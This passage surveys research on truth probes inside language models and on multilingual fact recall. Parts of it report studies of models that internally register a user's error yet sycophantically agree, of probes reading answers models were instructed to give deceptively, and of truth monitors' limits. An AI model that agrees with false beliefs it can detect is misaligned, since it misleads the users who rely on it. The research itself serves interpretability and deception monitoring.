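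Asking for a judgement helped some probes generalize. In Llama-3.1-8B at layer 25, the average AUROC of the A1 probe on simple facts rose from 0.96 to 1.0. The A2 probe, which had transferred only weakly from bare statements, reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, the clearest improvement was in transfer from counting to simple facts. No instruction made the probes generalize well to the harder tasks, and with some instructions truth became readable only at a later layer, especially for F3.

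Poulis and colleagues ran controls to find out what had changed the directions. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. But when they kept the question, dropped "Answer" and read the state at the statement's own full stop, the directions were again close to those for bare statements. A prompt that opened with a meaningless sentence and ended with "Answer:" also changed the directions, but less than a request for a judgement did, and it didn't improve generalization.

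These controls suggest that much of the difference comes from where the probe reads. At the end of a statement, the model's state may register whether the statement is true. After "Answer:", the model is about to give a verdict, so a probe there may partly read that verdict. Marks and Tegmark's patching distinguished the same two positions, the full stop and the end of the prompt. But the better generalization seems to depend on the request to judge, since the meaningless sentence didn't produce it.

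The distinction matters if the model has been told to lie. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites an experiment that trained linear probes to predict the answer a model had been instructed to give, truthful or not. The probes did best around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B (0.44) and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B (0.50), close to the layers where other probes read truth.

### Context rotates the direction

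A passage that comes before a statement can also change how a model represents its truth. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tested this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they told the model to write a completion that either supported or refuted it, both with and without a background passage. They then subtracted the state just before the false completion from the state just before the true one. This gave one truth vector with context (v_c) and one without (v_n), and they calculated the angle θ between them:

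> cos θ = (v_c · v_n) / (|v_c| · |v_n|)

An angle of 0° means that context left the direction unchanged, and 90° means that the two directions have nothing in common.

In the early layers of all four models, the angle was close to 90°. It then fell sharply and reached its lowest point around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B (a relative depth of 0.47) and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. The angle never reached zero, so even at the best layer, a truth direction fitted without context is only approximately right for a statement with context.

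With most datasets, the angle stayed roughly level in the later layers, but in three of the models it rose again when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. Throughout, such passages changed the direction more than passages that agreed with what the model had learned. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that the later layers are still processing the conflict between the passage and the model's training.

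The angle measures how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. It isn't a direct measure of truth, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both vectors and leave the angle the same. Adarsh and colleagues' separate probes for truth are better evidence about depth, and their accuracy also often peaked in the middle layers.

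Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth probes transferred well between short conversations that ended in a lie, but poorly to longer ones. A direction that works at the end of a one-sentence prompt may therefore not work in an ordinary chat.

### Why a "truth layer" needs a task, a prompt and a criterion

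In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe can read a statement's truth at layer 4 if it is trained and tested on affirmative sentences about cities, with nothing else in the prompt. If the probe must also handle negation, truth becomes readable in the middle layers. If the statements are sums instead of sentences about cities, it becomes readable even later. Adding "Answer:" to the prompt changes the direction that the probe has to find.

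Even when the task and prompt stay the same, the layer that looks best can depend on the criterion used to choose it. Bürger and colleagues chose their layer using the ratio of the distance between true and false states to the spread within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaked at different layers across their own tasks. Other researchers choose the layer with the highest AUROC. By that measure, the best layer for a single truth direction ranged from 0.36 to 0.63 in relative depth across the 14 small models in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*.

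If we require an AUROC of 0.90, truth can be read along a single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B for statements about common facts, but at no layer for statements about more obscure ones. At its best layer, 16 of 28, the direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of statements about common facts and 0.792 on 250 pairs about obscure facts. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of the obscure facts, so it may have had no basis for judging many of them. A full linear probe at the same layer scored higher on both sets, with 0.989 and 0.854, so readability also depends on the type of probe. On a harder mixture of statements, readability rose gradually towards layer 16, with no sudden increase to show where a verdict appeared.

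A high AUROC may also not be enough for a truth monitor. The general direction in *Social Priors* had a median AUROC of 0.96 on new statements across 15 models. But it detected only about half of the statements it should have at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about three quarters at 5%.

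## What produces the truth signal, and does the model use it?

A language model learns to predict text that nobody has labeled as true or false, so it isn't obvious why its internal states should separate true statements from false ones. One group of researchers built a transformer small enough to trace step by step how this separation arises. Others searched larger models for the attention heads, MLPs and neurons that produce the truth signal, and a few tested whether the signal affects the output.

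### Why tracking truth helps with prediction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that false statements tend to occur near other false statements. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

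They looked for such clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. About 2% of the mentions were labelled "certainly false", and two mentions from the same article shared this label about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. "The talks did not take place" would count as false even if it were accurate.

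For a cleaner test, Ravfogel and colleagues invented a world in which each subject has one correct answer. Each training sequence contains a subject, an answer, a second subject and a second answer, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are 100 possible answers. If a model ignores the first answer, the best probability it can give to the correct second answer is:

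> 0.8 + 0.2 / 100 = 0.802

If it checks the first answer, it can raise this to more than 0.99 after "France Paris" and lower it to 0.01 after "France Rome". With a very large number of possible answers, the average saving in prediction error is:

> saving in bits = −ρ · log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) · log₂ (1 − ρ)

This gives 1 bit if half the sequences are true, 0.72 bits if 80% are, and 0.08 bits if 99% are, so a model gains less from tracking truth when false text is rarer.

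### How a single layer can separate true from false

The model has one attention layer with a single head and no MLP. In the simplest version, the head gives equal weight to the current position and every earlier one. Only the value matrix is trained, and it determines what each token contributes to the positions that attend to it. Every word has an input direction, which marks its presence in the text, and a separate output direction, which raises its score as a prediction.

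The value matrix acquires its structure in phases:

1. It maps each subject to the output direction of its correct answer, so "France" raises the score of "Paris". This is ordinary recall.
2. It makes each subject subtract its own input direction, and each answer subtract its own output direction.
3. It maps each answer back to the input direction of the subject it belongs to, so "Rome" adds the direction for "Italy".

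After training, the words contribute:

> "France": out(Paris) − in(France)
>
> "Paris": in(France) − out(Paris)
>
> "Rome": in(Italy) − out(Rome)

If every term has a strength of 1, the contributions of "France" and "Paris" cancel completely, while those of "France" and "Rome" leave four terms at right angles, with a combined length of √4 = 2. In effect, this compares the expected answer with the one given.

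The remainder points in a different direction for each wrong pair, so it isn't yet a truth direction. Layer normalization, which rescales the whole state to a fixed length, turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. Suppose that fixed length is 1, and that the rest of the state has a length of 1 and is at right angles to the remainder. After "France Paris", the remainder is zero and the total length is 1, so rescaling changes nothing. After "France Rome", the remainder has a length of 2 and the total length is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, so rescaling shrinks the rest of the state to about 0.45. Part of the rest only marks the position, so before rescaling it is the same in every sequence. After rescaling, it is smaller for wrong pairs, and a linear probe can read truth from its size.

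The same shrinking lowers the score of the predicted second answer, so the model is less confident after a false statement. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalization, no linear probe can separate true from false at the first answer in a model with this structure.

They then trained all the parts of a one-layer model on data with 512 subjects and 512 answers, in which 99% of the sequences were true. The model memorized the correct answers within 1,000 batches. Truth became linearly readable quite suddenly after about 7,500 batches, at roughly the same time as the model became less confident after false statements. As in the simpler version, a probe failed just before the normalization step and worked just after it. When all the training sequences were true, this model never developed a truth direction, although the simpler version did.

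Models with two or three layers didn't always solve the task in the same place. In some runs, the model computed truth at the first answer and copied the result to the second subject. In others, it computed truth at the second subject, directly from both earlier words. So a transformer may have no fixed layer and position for computing truth, even for one task and one kind of training data.

### Signs of the same process in larger models

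Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers with MLPs and up to nine layers on English sentences about facts, again pairing true statements with true ones and false with false. These models also memorized the facts first and separated true from false later. But they trained each model on only one type of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment can't show whether a truth direction shared by many topics would form this way.

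They tested two predictions of the theory in Llama-3-8B. The first was that false statements would lead the model to predict more falsehood, and so lower the probability it gives to a correct answer that follows. After two false sentences, that probability was less than a quarter of its value after two true ones. The second was that moving the model's state towards truth would partly reverse this drop. At layer 11 (a relative depth of 0.34), the researchers added three times the difference between the average true state and the average false one, which tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

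Both results fit the theory, but a model that only imitates the pattern of wrong answers in its prompt would also become less accurate after false sentences. Neither result shows that Llama detects falsehood by cancelling expected and observed answers. Ravfogel and colleagues present the toy model as a proof of concept and think real models are unlikely to use exactly the same mechanism.

### Attention supports the signal and MLPs push against it

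*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a single-author study of 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, examines which parts of a layer contribute to the truth signal. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Subtracting the model's internal state for one sentence from its state for the other cancels most of what the sentences share, and the study uses the main direction of these differences as the truth direction.

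A control in the study rules out the explanation that the direction's AUROC of 0.938 at the best layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B was partly luck. In a permutation test that repeated the whole search over layers 200 times, 5% of the searches scored above 0.664, and none reached 0.938.

The other explanation is that the direction merely identifies the answer word. When the study left out the full stop and read the state at the answer itself, the AUROC at layer 0, before any layer had processed the input, averaged 0.534 across six models. With the full stop, it was exactly 0.5. The truth signal also looked simpler at the answer word, where a probe using the whole state beat the single direction by an average of only 0.016, compared with 0.094 at the full stop.

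At the layer where truth was most readable, it was more readable from attention's output than from the MLP's in all 14 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC was 0.887 for attention and 0.814 for the MLP. The reading position probably explains part of this difference, because a full stop contains nothing about the Sun and attention has to bring all of that information there. The attention heads might be copying a truth signal that MLPs had already computed at the word "planet".

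One layer later, the MLP's output pointed towards the false side of the direction in every model. This was a reversal from the previous layer in all models but Microsoft's Phi-2. In the study's own check, fitting the direction at a different layer usually moved the reversal too, which ruled out a specific layer where MLPs start to erase the truth signal.

A direction fitted after a layer's MLP already includes that MLP's output, so the two tend to agree. When the study fitted the direction just before the MLP, the MLP generally opposed it within the same layer, while attention supported it. MLPs therefore seem to oppose the current truth direction at many depths, which would help explain why the direction changes from layer to layer.

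To test the effect of each part, the study switched off either the MLPs or attention for the three layers after the most readable one. It then fitted a new truth direction at the end of those layers:

| Model | AUROC before the three layers | After them, unchanged | With MLPs off | With attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.793 | 0.712 | 0.815 | 0.708 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 | 0.740 | 0.847 | 0.593 |
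| Phi-2 | 0.694 | 0.655 | 0.711 | 0.630 |
| Granite-3b | 0.682 | 0.570 | 0.701 | 0.581 |

Switching off the MLPs made truth more readable in all nine models tested this way. Removing only the part of an MLP's output that lies along the truth direction raised the AUROC in 17 of 18 tests, but by just 0.014 on average. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, so this part of the output does weaken the truth signal, but it explains little of the decline. Keeping that part and removing the rest of the output lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 in three of six models. Later layers in those three seem to use some of the rest of the output to rebuild the truth signal.

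Several of the study's advance predictions failed. The author expected no opposition between attention and the MLP in Phi-2, where both process the same input in parallel, but it was there. The two Granite models, which send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, were expected to behave like the other models, but in the larger one the MLP supported the truth direction. The author also predicted that models trained to imitate a larger model would arrange their truth directions for different topics similarly because of this shared history. But two models trained without such a teacher resembled the rest of the group more closely than Gemma-2-2B and both Llama models did.

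### Neurons that favour the correct answer

Some researchers have looked for the signal in individual neurons. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, gave six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters questions with one correct and one incorrect option. They estimated each neuron's contribution to an answer by raising its activation in small steps from a baseline to its actual value:

> contribution = (activation − baseline) × average change in the answer's probability per unit of activation

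If a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2, and each unit of activation adds 0.03 to the probability of the correct option and subtracts 0.01 from that of the incorrect one, the neuron contributes 0.06 to the correct option and −0.02 to the incorrect one. The difference, 0.08, is positive, so the neuron favours the correct answer. Li and colleagues kept neurons that were among the most influential on at least 40% of the questions, then tested on a separate half of the data whether they consistently favoured correct answers.

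This left between 35 and 655 "truth neurons" per model, mostly in the middle layers, with a smaller group in later ones. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy in all six models. The effect was largest in Llama-3.1-8B, where switching off 37 neurons reduced accuracy from 62% to 43%, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 62%. Accuracy also fell on two other sets of questions, though Qwen2.5-3B did slightly better on one of them.

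These neurons clearly affect the answers, but they may do more than represent truth. In OLMo-2-7B, switching them off reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 51% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model could have lost the ability to distinguish true from false, or the ability to handle multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues also adjusted the selection threshold by hand for each model, partly to avoid choosing so few neurons that switching them off had little effect. Random neurons are a weak comparison too, since many of them may be inactive on these questions, and equally active neurons would be a better control.

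Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, used a simpler search. "Value vector" is another name for a neuron's output vector. For each question, they ran the model once with each possible answer and checked which answer activated each neuron most at the last token. Most neurons did no better than chance, but on science questions with eight options, some were most active for the correct answer about 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Other neurons were consistently least active for the correct answer. The best neurons of both types were all in the middle and final layers.

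A neuron's activation was informative only when compared with its activations for other answers to the same question. For example, a neuron might have activations of 5 for a true answer and 4 for a false one on one question, but 2 and 1 on the next. No fixed threshold would separate the true answers from the false ones, so such a neuron can't be used to judge a single statement in isolation. The best neurons were still useful as a group. When Liu and colleagues chose neurons using 30 labelled questions per dataset and combined their votes, Gemma-2-2B's average accuracy over ten datasets was 70%.

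When Liu and colleagues replaced every noun with a placeholder, accuracy fell to 44%, compared with 29% for guessing. The neurons therefore respond mostly to content rather than sentence structure. But several of the datasets ask for the most sensible continuation of a story or dialogue, so the neurons may track plausibility as much as truth. They didn't switch the neurons off, so their results show that the information can be read from the neurons but don't show whether the model uses it.

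### What lies behind a probe's score

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* trains linear probes for truthfulness, toxicity, sentiment and reasoning, then uses cross-layer transcoders to find the features that contribute to each probe's score. It uses the same method to find the features that contribute to the model's next token, and compares the two sets.

In Gemma-2-2B, they removed different groups of features at layer 14 while the model processed statements:

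| Features removed | Average truth score | Prompts where the top next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.87 | 0% |
| Only in the truth circuit | 29.84 | 25% |
| Only in the next-token circuit | 41.84 | 100% |
| In both circuits | 2.93 | 67% |

The paper concludes that a model uses largely separate circuits to represent a concept and to choose its next token. The toxicity results fit this conclusion, since removing the features found only in the probe's circuit cut the toxicity score by 60% without changing any next token. The truth results fit it less well, because most of the truth score depended on features that also helped to choose the next token. The paper attributes this to fact-checking being more spread out. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the truth circuit hardly changed the truth score.

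The probe's circuit also varied from one statement to the next, but across the four concepts, the most informative features recurred 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. So each probe's circuit seems to have a common core of features, plus others that depend on the prompt. Circuits for neighbouring layers overlapped little in the early layers, but by about the middle of the model they shared roughly 90% of their features. This high overlap is partly expected, since features that feed a probe at one layer can also feed a probe at the next. Few features appeared in the circuits for more than one concept.

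Some of the core features for truth seem to reflect the topics and style of the dataset. One responded to the names of cities and countries, which helps with false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Another responded to factual claims in the style of a news agency, and a third to people's names and academic institutions. A probe that relies on such features could do well on similar statements without detecting a general truth signal.

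### Does the signal affect the answer?

When Marks and Tegmark moved Llama-2-13B's states along a truth direction, the model began to treat false statements as true. Along with the steering of Llama-3-8B, this shows that later layers respond to the direction. But steering adds a signal that the model didn't produce, so removing the model's own signal is a better test of whether the model relies on it.

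*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* examines sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the study measured how much each attention head's output differed between true and false statements, and between prompts where the user was right and prompts where the user was wrong. It calls the true-false contrast "lying", although the model isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. Many of the same heads were also involved in a separate test where the models were told to lie.

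The most important heads for the two contrasts overlapped heavily. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. Earlier studies of models with 3 to 4 billion parameters found little overlap, but they compared directions in the residual stream. Two tasks can use the same heads even if those heads write in different directions.

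When the study set the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model agreed with users' false beliefs 81% of the time, up from 28%. Its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed, going from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore help the model contradict a mistaken user, but it can judge facts without them. One of them is in layer 15 of 26 (a relative depth of 0.58), close to the depths where other studies found truth to be readable. The same check is less informative for Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy was no better than guessing, at 50% both before and after.

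In larger models, showing that the heads were necessary was harder, perhaps because other heads can do the same job. The study instead removed the direction that separates prompts where the user is mistaken from prompts where the user is correct. This raised the rate of sycophantic agreement by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B.

These results support the view that a model can detect a user's mistake and still agree, and they are the best evidence here that something related to the truth signal affects behaviour. But the heads aren't dedicated to truth. Many of them also mattered when users expressed opinions on questions with no factual answer, although the direction they wrote in was almost at right angles to the direction for factual errors. Probes trained on sycophancy were also only moderately good at separating true statements from false ones,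 with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth.

### Truth or compliance?

Even a signal that affects the answer may not represent truth. As *The Truth Was Never Gone* warns, a probe may instead track whether the model is complying with its instructions. Researchers can separate the two only if some prompts ask for a wrong answer:

| Instruction | Answer | Is it true? | Does it comply? |
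|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of France | Paris | yes | yes |
| Name the capital of France | Rome | no | no |
| Name a city that isn't the capital of France | Paris | yes | no |
| Name a city that isn't the capital of France | Rome | no | yes |

Suppose a probe's score is a sum of both properties, each counted as 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no":

> score = a · truth + b · compliance

If a is 1 and b is 2, the score is 3 in the first row and −3 in the second, so the probe appears to detect truth perfectly. The score is −1 in the third row and 1 in the fourth, so the probe scores the false answer above the true one. The arithmetic is the same as for a probe that works on affirmative statements and fails on negated ones.

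The search for truth neurons can't distinguish neurons that track truth from those that track compliance. Li and colleagues told the models to choose the correct option and kept only the questions they answered correctly, so the true option was always both the one the model was told to choose and the one it chose. The search would therefore also find neurons that help a model follow the instruction or commit to its preferred option. Repeating it with an instruction to choose the wrong option would help to tell them apart. Neurons that track truth should still favour the correct option, while those that track compliance should switch to the incorrect one.

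Statements without instructions, like those in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, avoid this confusion because they give the model nothing to comply with. But a direction fitted to them still needs testing on a model that is following an instruction to deceive.

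## Does a fact asked for in another language pass through the same layers?

To answer a French question about Thailand, a model has to recall a fact and express it in French, so a single prompt can test the claims about both language and facts. Several studies suggest that Llama models recall the answer in a form close to English and convert it into the language of the question near the final layers. The studies disagree about which step usually fails when a model gets a fact wrong in another language. There is little evidence on whether truth directions carry over between languages.

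### Three places where an answer can go wrong

Suppose a model correctly continues "The main religion in Thailand is" with "Buddhism", but continues "La principale religion pratiquée en Thaïlande est le" with "christianisme". (This error is invented.) It could arise at any of three steps:

1. The early layers don't convert the French question into the form that the model uses for the English one.
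2. The conversion works, but the middle layers fail to recall Buddhism.
3. The middle layers recall Buddhism, but the last layers fail to turn it into "bouddhisme".

The logit lens can help identify the third failure, because "Buddhism" would rank above "christianisme" in the middle layers and below it later. If "Buddhism" never ranks higher, the lens can't distinguish the first failure from the second. One could then copy the state at "Thailand" from the English prompt into the French one. If this corrects the answer, the French name's state was probably the problem.

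The model might also have learned the fact only from English text and stored it where French prompts don't activate it. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) distinguishes facts that a model stores in separate neurons for each language, facts it stores in shared neurons, and facts it transfers to a language whose training text didn't contain them.

### Relation, language, answer

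In an early study, *How Do Multilingual Models Remember?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested whether the standard account of recall holds in two highly multilingual models, XGLM and mT5. XGLM is an ordinary left-to-right model with 32 layers and 7.5 billion parameters. mT5 has 3.7 billion parameters and two stacks of 24 layers, one that processes the prompt and one that generates the answer.

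Causal tracing found no early MLP site in XGLM, even for English prompts, although the last token of the subject still mattered in the early layers. Information reached the end of the prompt in a more familiar order, the relation first and then the subject. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation did the most damage in the early and middle layers, while blocking attention to the subject did the most damage around layer 25.

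Fierro and colleagues then copied the last position's state from an English prompt into another prompt at the same layer. The examples below illustrate what happened in XGLM:

| English donor | Receiving prompt | Layers | Output | What the donor supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | From 13 | "Berlin" | The relation |
| The UK's capital is | El idioma oficial del Reino Unido es (the UK's official language is) | 15–21 | "Londres" | The relation, but not the language |
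| France's capital is | La capital del Reino Unido es (the UK's capital is) | From about 18 | "London" | The language, but not the answer |

By layer 22 (a relative depth of 0.69), the copied state contained the donor's complete answer, so the model would answer the first receiving prompt with "Paris". So in XGLM, the relation tends to reach the last position first, followed by the output language and then the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language arrive at about the same depth.

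A state for "capital of" taken from an English prompt works with a Spanish subject, so Fierro and colleagues conclude that the representations of subject and relation don't depend on the language. They consider the last step, extracting the answer, language-specific because information about the output language arrives before it. But they took states only from English prompts, and Qian and Scherrer found that other models switch to English earlier than to many other languages, so the order of these two steps might be different with a Korean prompt.

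The study also included only facts that the models recalled correctly. That left 1,812 facts in English but 116 in Korean for XGLM, partly because fewer Korean prompts ended where the answer belonged. The results therefore describe successful recall and don't explain the errors.

### Right in English until the last layers

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) examined the errors directly, writing prompts for 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They tested each of their two models in the languages it covered. In Llama-2-7B, the facts answered correctly in English and in French overlapped by 87%, compared with 62% for English and Chinese. In BLOOM-560M, a much smaller model, the figures were 63% and 54%.

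To find out what the states contained, they compared the last position's state across languages for three kinds of prompt pair: the same fact, the same relation with a different subject, and different relations. If "the capital of Canada" in English resembles "the capital of Spain" in French more than it resembles a question about religion, the state must contain something about the relation. Once it resembles the French question about Canada more than the one about Spain, it must also contain something about the subject or the answer. Together with the logit lens, these comparisons gave three stages:

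| Model | Relation becomes distinct | Answer begins to emerge | Conversion to the requested language begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (32 layers) | 9 (0.28) | 12 (0.38) | 28 (0.88) |
| BLOOM-560M (24 layers) | 9 (0.38) | 15 (0.63) | 19 (0.79) |

The middle stage was close to English in Llama-2 but mixed several languages in BLOOM, which fits the earlier evidence that a shared form need not be English.

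The two studies measured different things, so this order may not conflict with the one in XGLM, where the output language arrived before the answer. A state can contain a request for Spanish while the words it most resembles are still English, and the request may take effect only some layers later.

Wang and colleagues then looked at facts that the models got right in English but wrong in another language. On average, the correct answer rose in the rankings through the middle layers, as it did when the models answered correctly, and a wrong answer overtook it only in the last layers. For example, when asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, Llama-2 had "Amsterdam" as its top English candidate before it answered "La Haya" (The Hague). This would be the third kind of failure in the invented French example.

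They tried to repair such errors by skipping the last layers. For each language, they fitted a linear function that predicts the final state from the state at layer 30 in Llama-2 or layer 21 in BLOOM, using only facts that the model had answered correctly. The shortcut raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. These gains support the idea that some errors arise in the last layers, but the net number of errors fell by only about 16% in Llama-2 and 15% in BLOOM.

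### Wrong before the last layers

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, reached a different conclusion about where most errors arise. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, on facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model answered only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly. When it did, the logit lens typically ranked the English answer first at layer 21 (0.75 of the model's depth) and the answer in the requested language first in the last layers.

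Among the wrong answers, the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21 in only 21.7% of cases. The other 78.3% seemed to have gone wrong earlier, during or before recall.

The choice of facts probably explains part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues selected facts that their models could recall in English, while Lu and colleagues counted every error. Lu's model answered only 61% of the English test prompts correctly, so many of its failures in Japanese or French may involve facts it couldn't recall in any language.

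The split also depends on which layer one looks at. The share of errors with a correct English answer on top stayed between 22% and 25% from layer 21 to layer 25, but was 51% at layer 26. Some of this jump may be spurious, because the study also counted fragments of the correct answer. Not every correct answer took the detour through English either, since in about a quarter of them the English version wasn't on top at layer 21.

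Lu and colleagues argue that the model often has the abilities it needs but doesn't use them fully. When they gave it the English answer and asked for a translation, it was right 56.1% of the time. Recall and translation both relied on the MLPs in layers 22 to 27, but the neurons' activity in the two tasks had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5. To make recall more like translation, they subtracted the average state in recall prompts from the average state in translation prompts, and added the resulting translation vector to the last position at layer 21. When the model had the correct English answer at that layer, this raised its final accuracy from 40% to 68%, averaged over the five languages.

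A second vector was meant to improve recall. In English prompts, the word for the relation, such as "religion", was the lens's top prediction at layer 16 in 43% of cases, compared with 33% in the other languages. Five solved examples in the prompt reduced this gap. Lu and colleagues averaged the states from such prompts over all languages and relations, and added the average at layer 3 to prompts without examples. The correct English answer then led at layer 21 in 52% of non-English prompts, up from 29%. The two vectors changed the accuracy of the final answers as follows:

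| Language | Original | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

The vectors helped most with Chinese, Japanese and Korean. French gained only two points, so neither vector is likely to fix the Thailand example. The model had already converted 72% of its correct English answers into French.

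The recall vector also raised English accuracy by 11 points, so it doesn't only fix a failure specific to other languages. It may indicate that the prompt calls for a short factual answer. And because a change at layer 3 can affect every later layer, the improvement doesn't show which layer caused the failure.

An ablation gives better evidence that the languages share components. For each relation, Lu and colleagues found the five attention heads that mattered most in English and disabled them for queries in the other languages. Accuracy fell sharply on facts the model had answered correctly, but disabling the heads had little effect on those it had got wrong. This is consistent with the model having failed to use those heads for the facts it got wrong, although an answer with an already low score also can't fall much further.

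### Translating the question and the answer

Lu and colleagues used three separate prompts to have the model translate the question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back. This could help if models recall facts best in English, but the model did worse than with the two vectors. They attribute the result to translation errors that build up from step to step.

A Chinese prompt asked for the original language of Victor Hugo's novel *Notre-Dame de Paris*, but the model translated it as a question about Notre Dame Cathedral and answered "Latin". In another case, the model turned an unfinished sentence about how biologists classify the frog into a complete one, leaving no gap for the answer. It also correctly identified Hebrew's language family in English but failed to translate the family's name into the expected Chinese term.

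Wang and colleagues had a similar result with Google Translate, so a weak translator isn't the whole explanation. Translating both ways lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 71.5% to 53.9%. Part of that loss could come from scoring, since a correct translation may use a different word from the reference answer. A model that converts internally avoids at least one of these problems, because its last layers can still draw on the original question.

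### Questions that need two facts

Completing "The capital of the country of citizenship of Anna Faris is" takes two steps, from the actress to the United States and from there to Washington. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed the sentence correctly in English but answered "Toronto" in Italian. They traced the neurons and attention heads involved with attribution patching, which quickly estimates the effect of many patches from the slope of the output.

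Many of the important neurons were the same across languages. One in layer 21 of 28 (0.75) represented the United States, and one in layer 24 (0.86) represented Washington. English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic shared seven of the ten most important heads. In the Anna Faris example, one head attended to information about the United States in English but about Canada in Italian. When the researchers strongly amplified the neurons for the United States and suppressed those for Canada, the Italian answer changed to "Washington".

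Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge but fails to access it. If so, the error in this example would occur at the second step, recall, and not at the final conversion. But forcing a strong signal for America into the model would favour "Washington" whatever the cause of the error. The model also correctly answered only 23% of the English questions in their main test, so missing knowledge or weak reasoning may explain many of its failures.

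They also trained only the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese examples, which raised average accuracy over eight languages from 15.3% to 18.6%. Accuracy improved even in languages that weren't in the training data, as one would expect if languages share these heads. However, training the 100 least important heads raised accuracy to 17.6%, about two thirds of that gain, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on choosing the most important heads.

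### Why some languages share facts and others don't

All of these studies examine models that were already trained, so they can't show why a fact learned in one language is sometimes unavailable in another. To find out, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained small transformers from scratch. Most had six layers and about 2 million parameters. The training data, written in two artificial languages, described when and where invented people were born and died. Each language had its own sentence templates, but names, cities and years were spelled the same in both.

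Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. After training, the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in. Their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the data.

Facts transferred only when the model developed a unified representation, meaning that it represented the same fact similarly in both languages. Blum and colleagues measured this with a score:

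> unification score = similarity between languages / similarity within a language

If states for the same fact have an average cosine similarity of 0.45 between languages and 0.90 within one language, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means the language hardly affects the state. Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. The separation by language appeared early in training and was strongest in the lower layers.

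Two properties of the data decided the outcome. The first is how well the language predicts the answer. Suppose Madrid is the answer in 30% of the Spanish examples but only 5% of the German ones. Before a model has learned where anyone was born, it can predict answers better by using the language. Training then favors keeping the languages apart, and the model may go on to store the facts separately. To test this, Blum and colleagues added new facts to one dataset so that each answer became equally common in both languages. In another, they used the same new facts to make the imbalance worse. Transfer was better with the balanced data, even though neither change added any facts stated in both languages.

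The second property is how easily the model can tell the languages apart. When every word was a single token, the model could identify the language from any template word. Transfer improved when the models read one character at a time and had to combine several characters to identify the language. Putting one language in capital letters made it easier to identify again, and transfer got worse.

This could help explain why French does better than Chinese in the studies of Llama models. French shares an alphabet and many tokens with English, whereas Chinese characters identify the language immediately. In four open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, Blum and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.69 between how much vocabulary a language shares with English and how consistent the models' answers in that language are with their English answers. But languages with more overlap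 may also have more training text, which could also explain the correlation.

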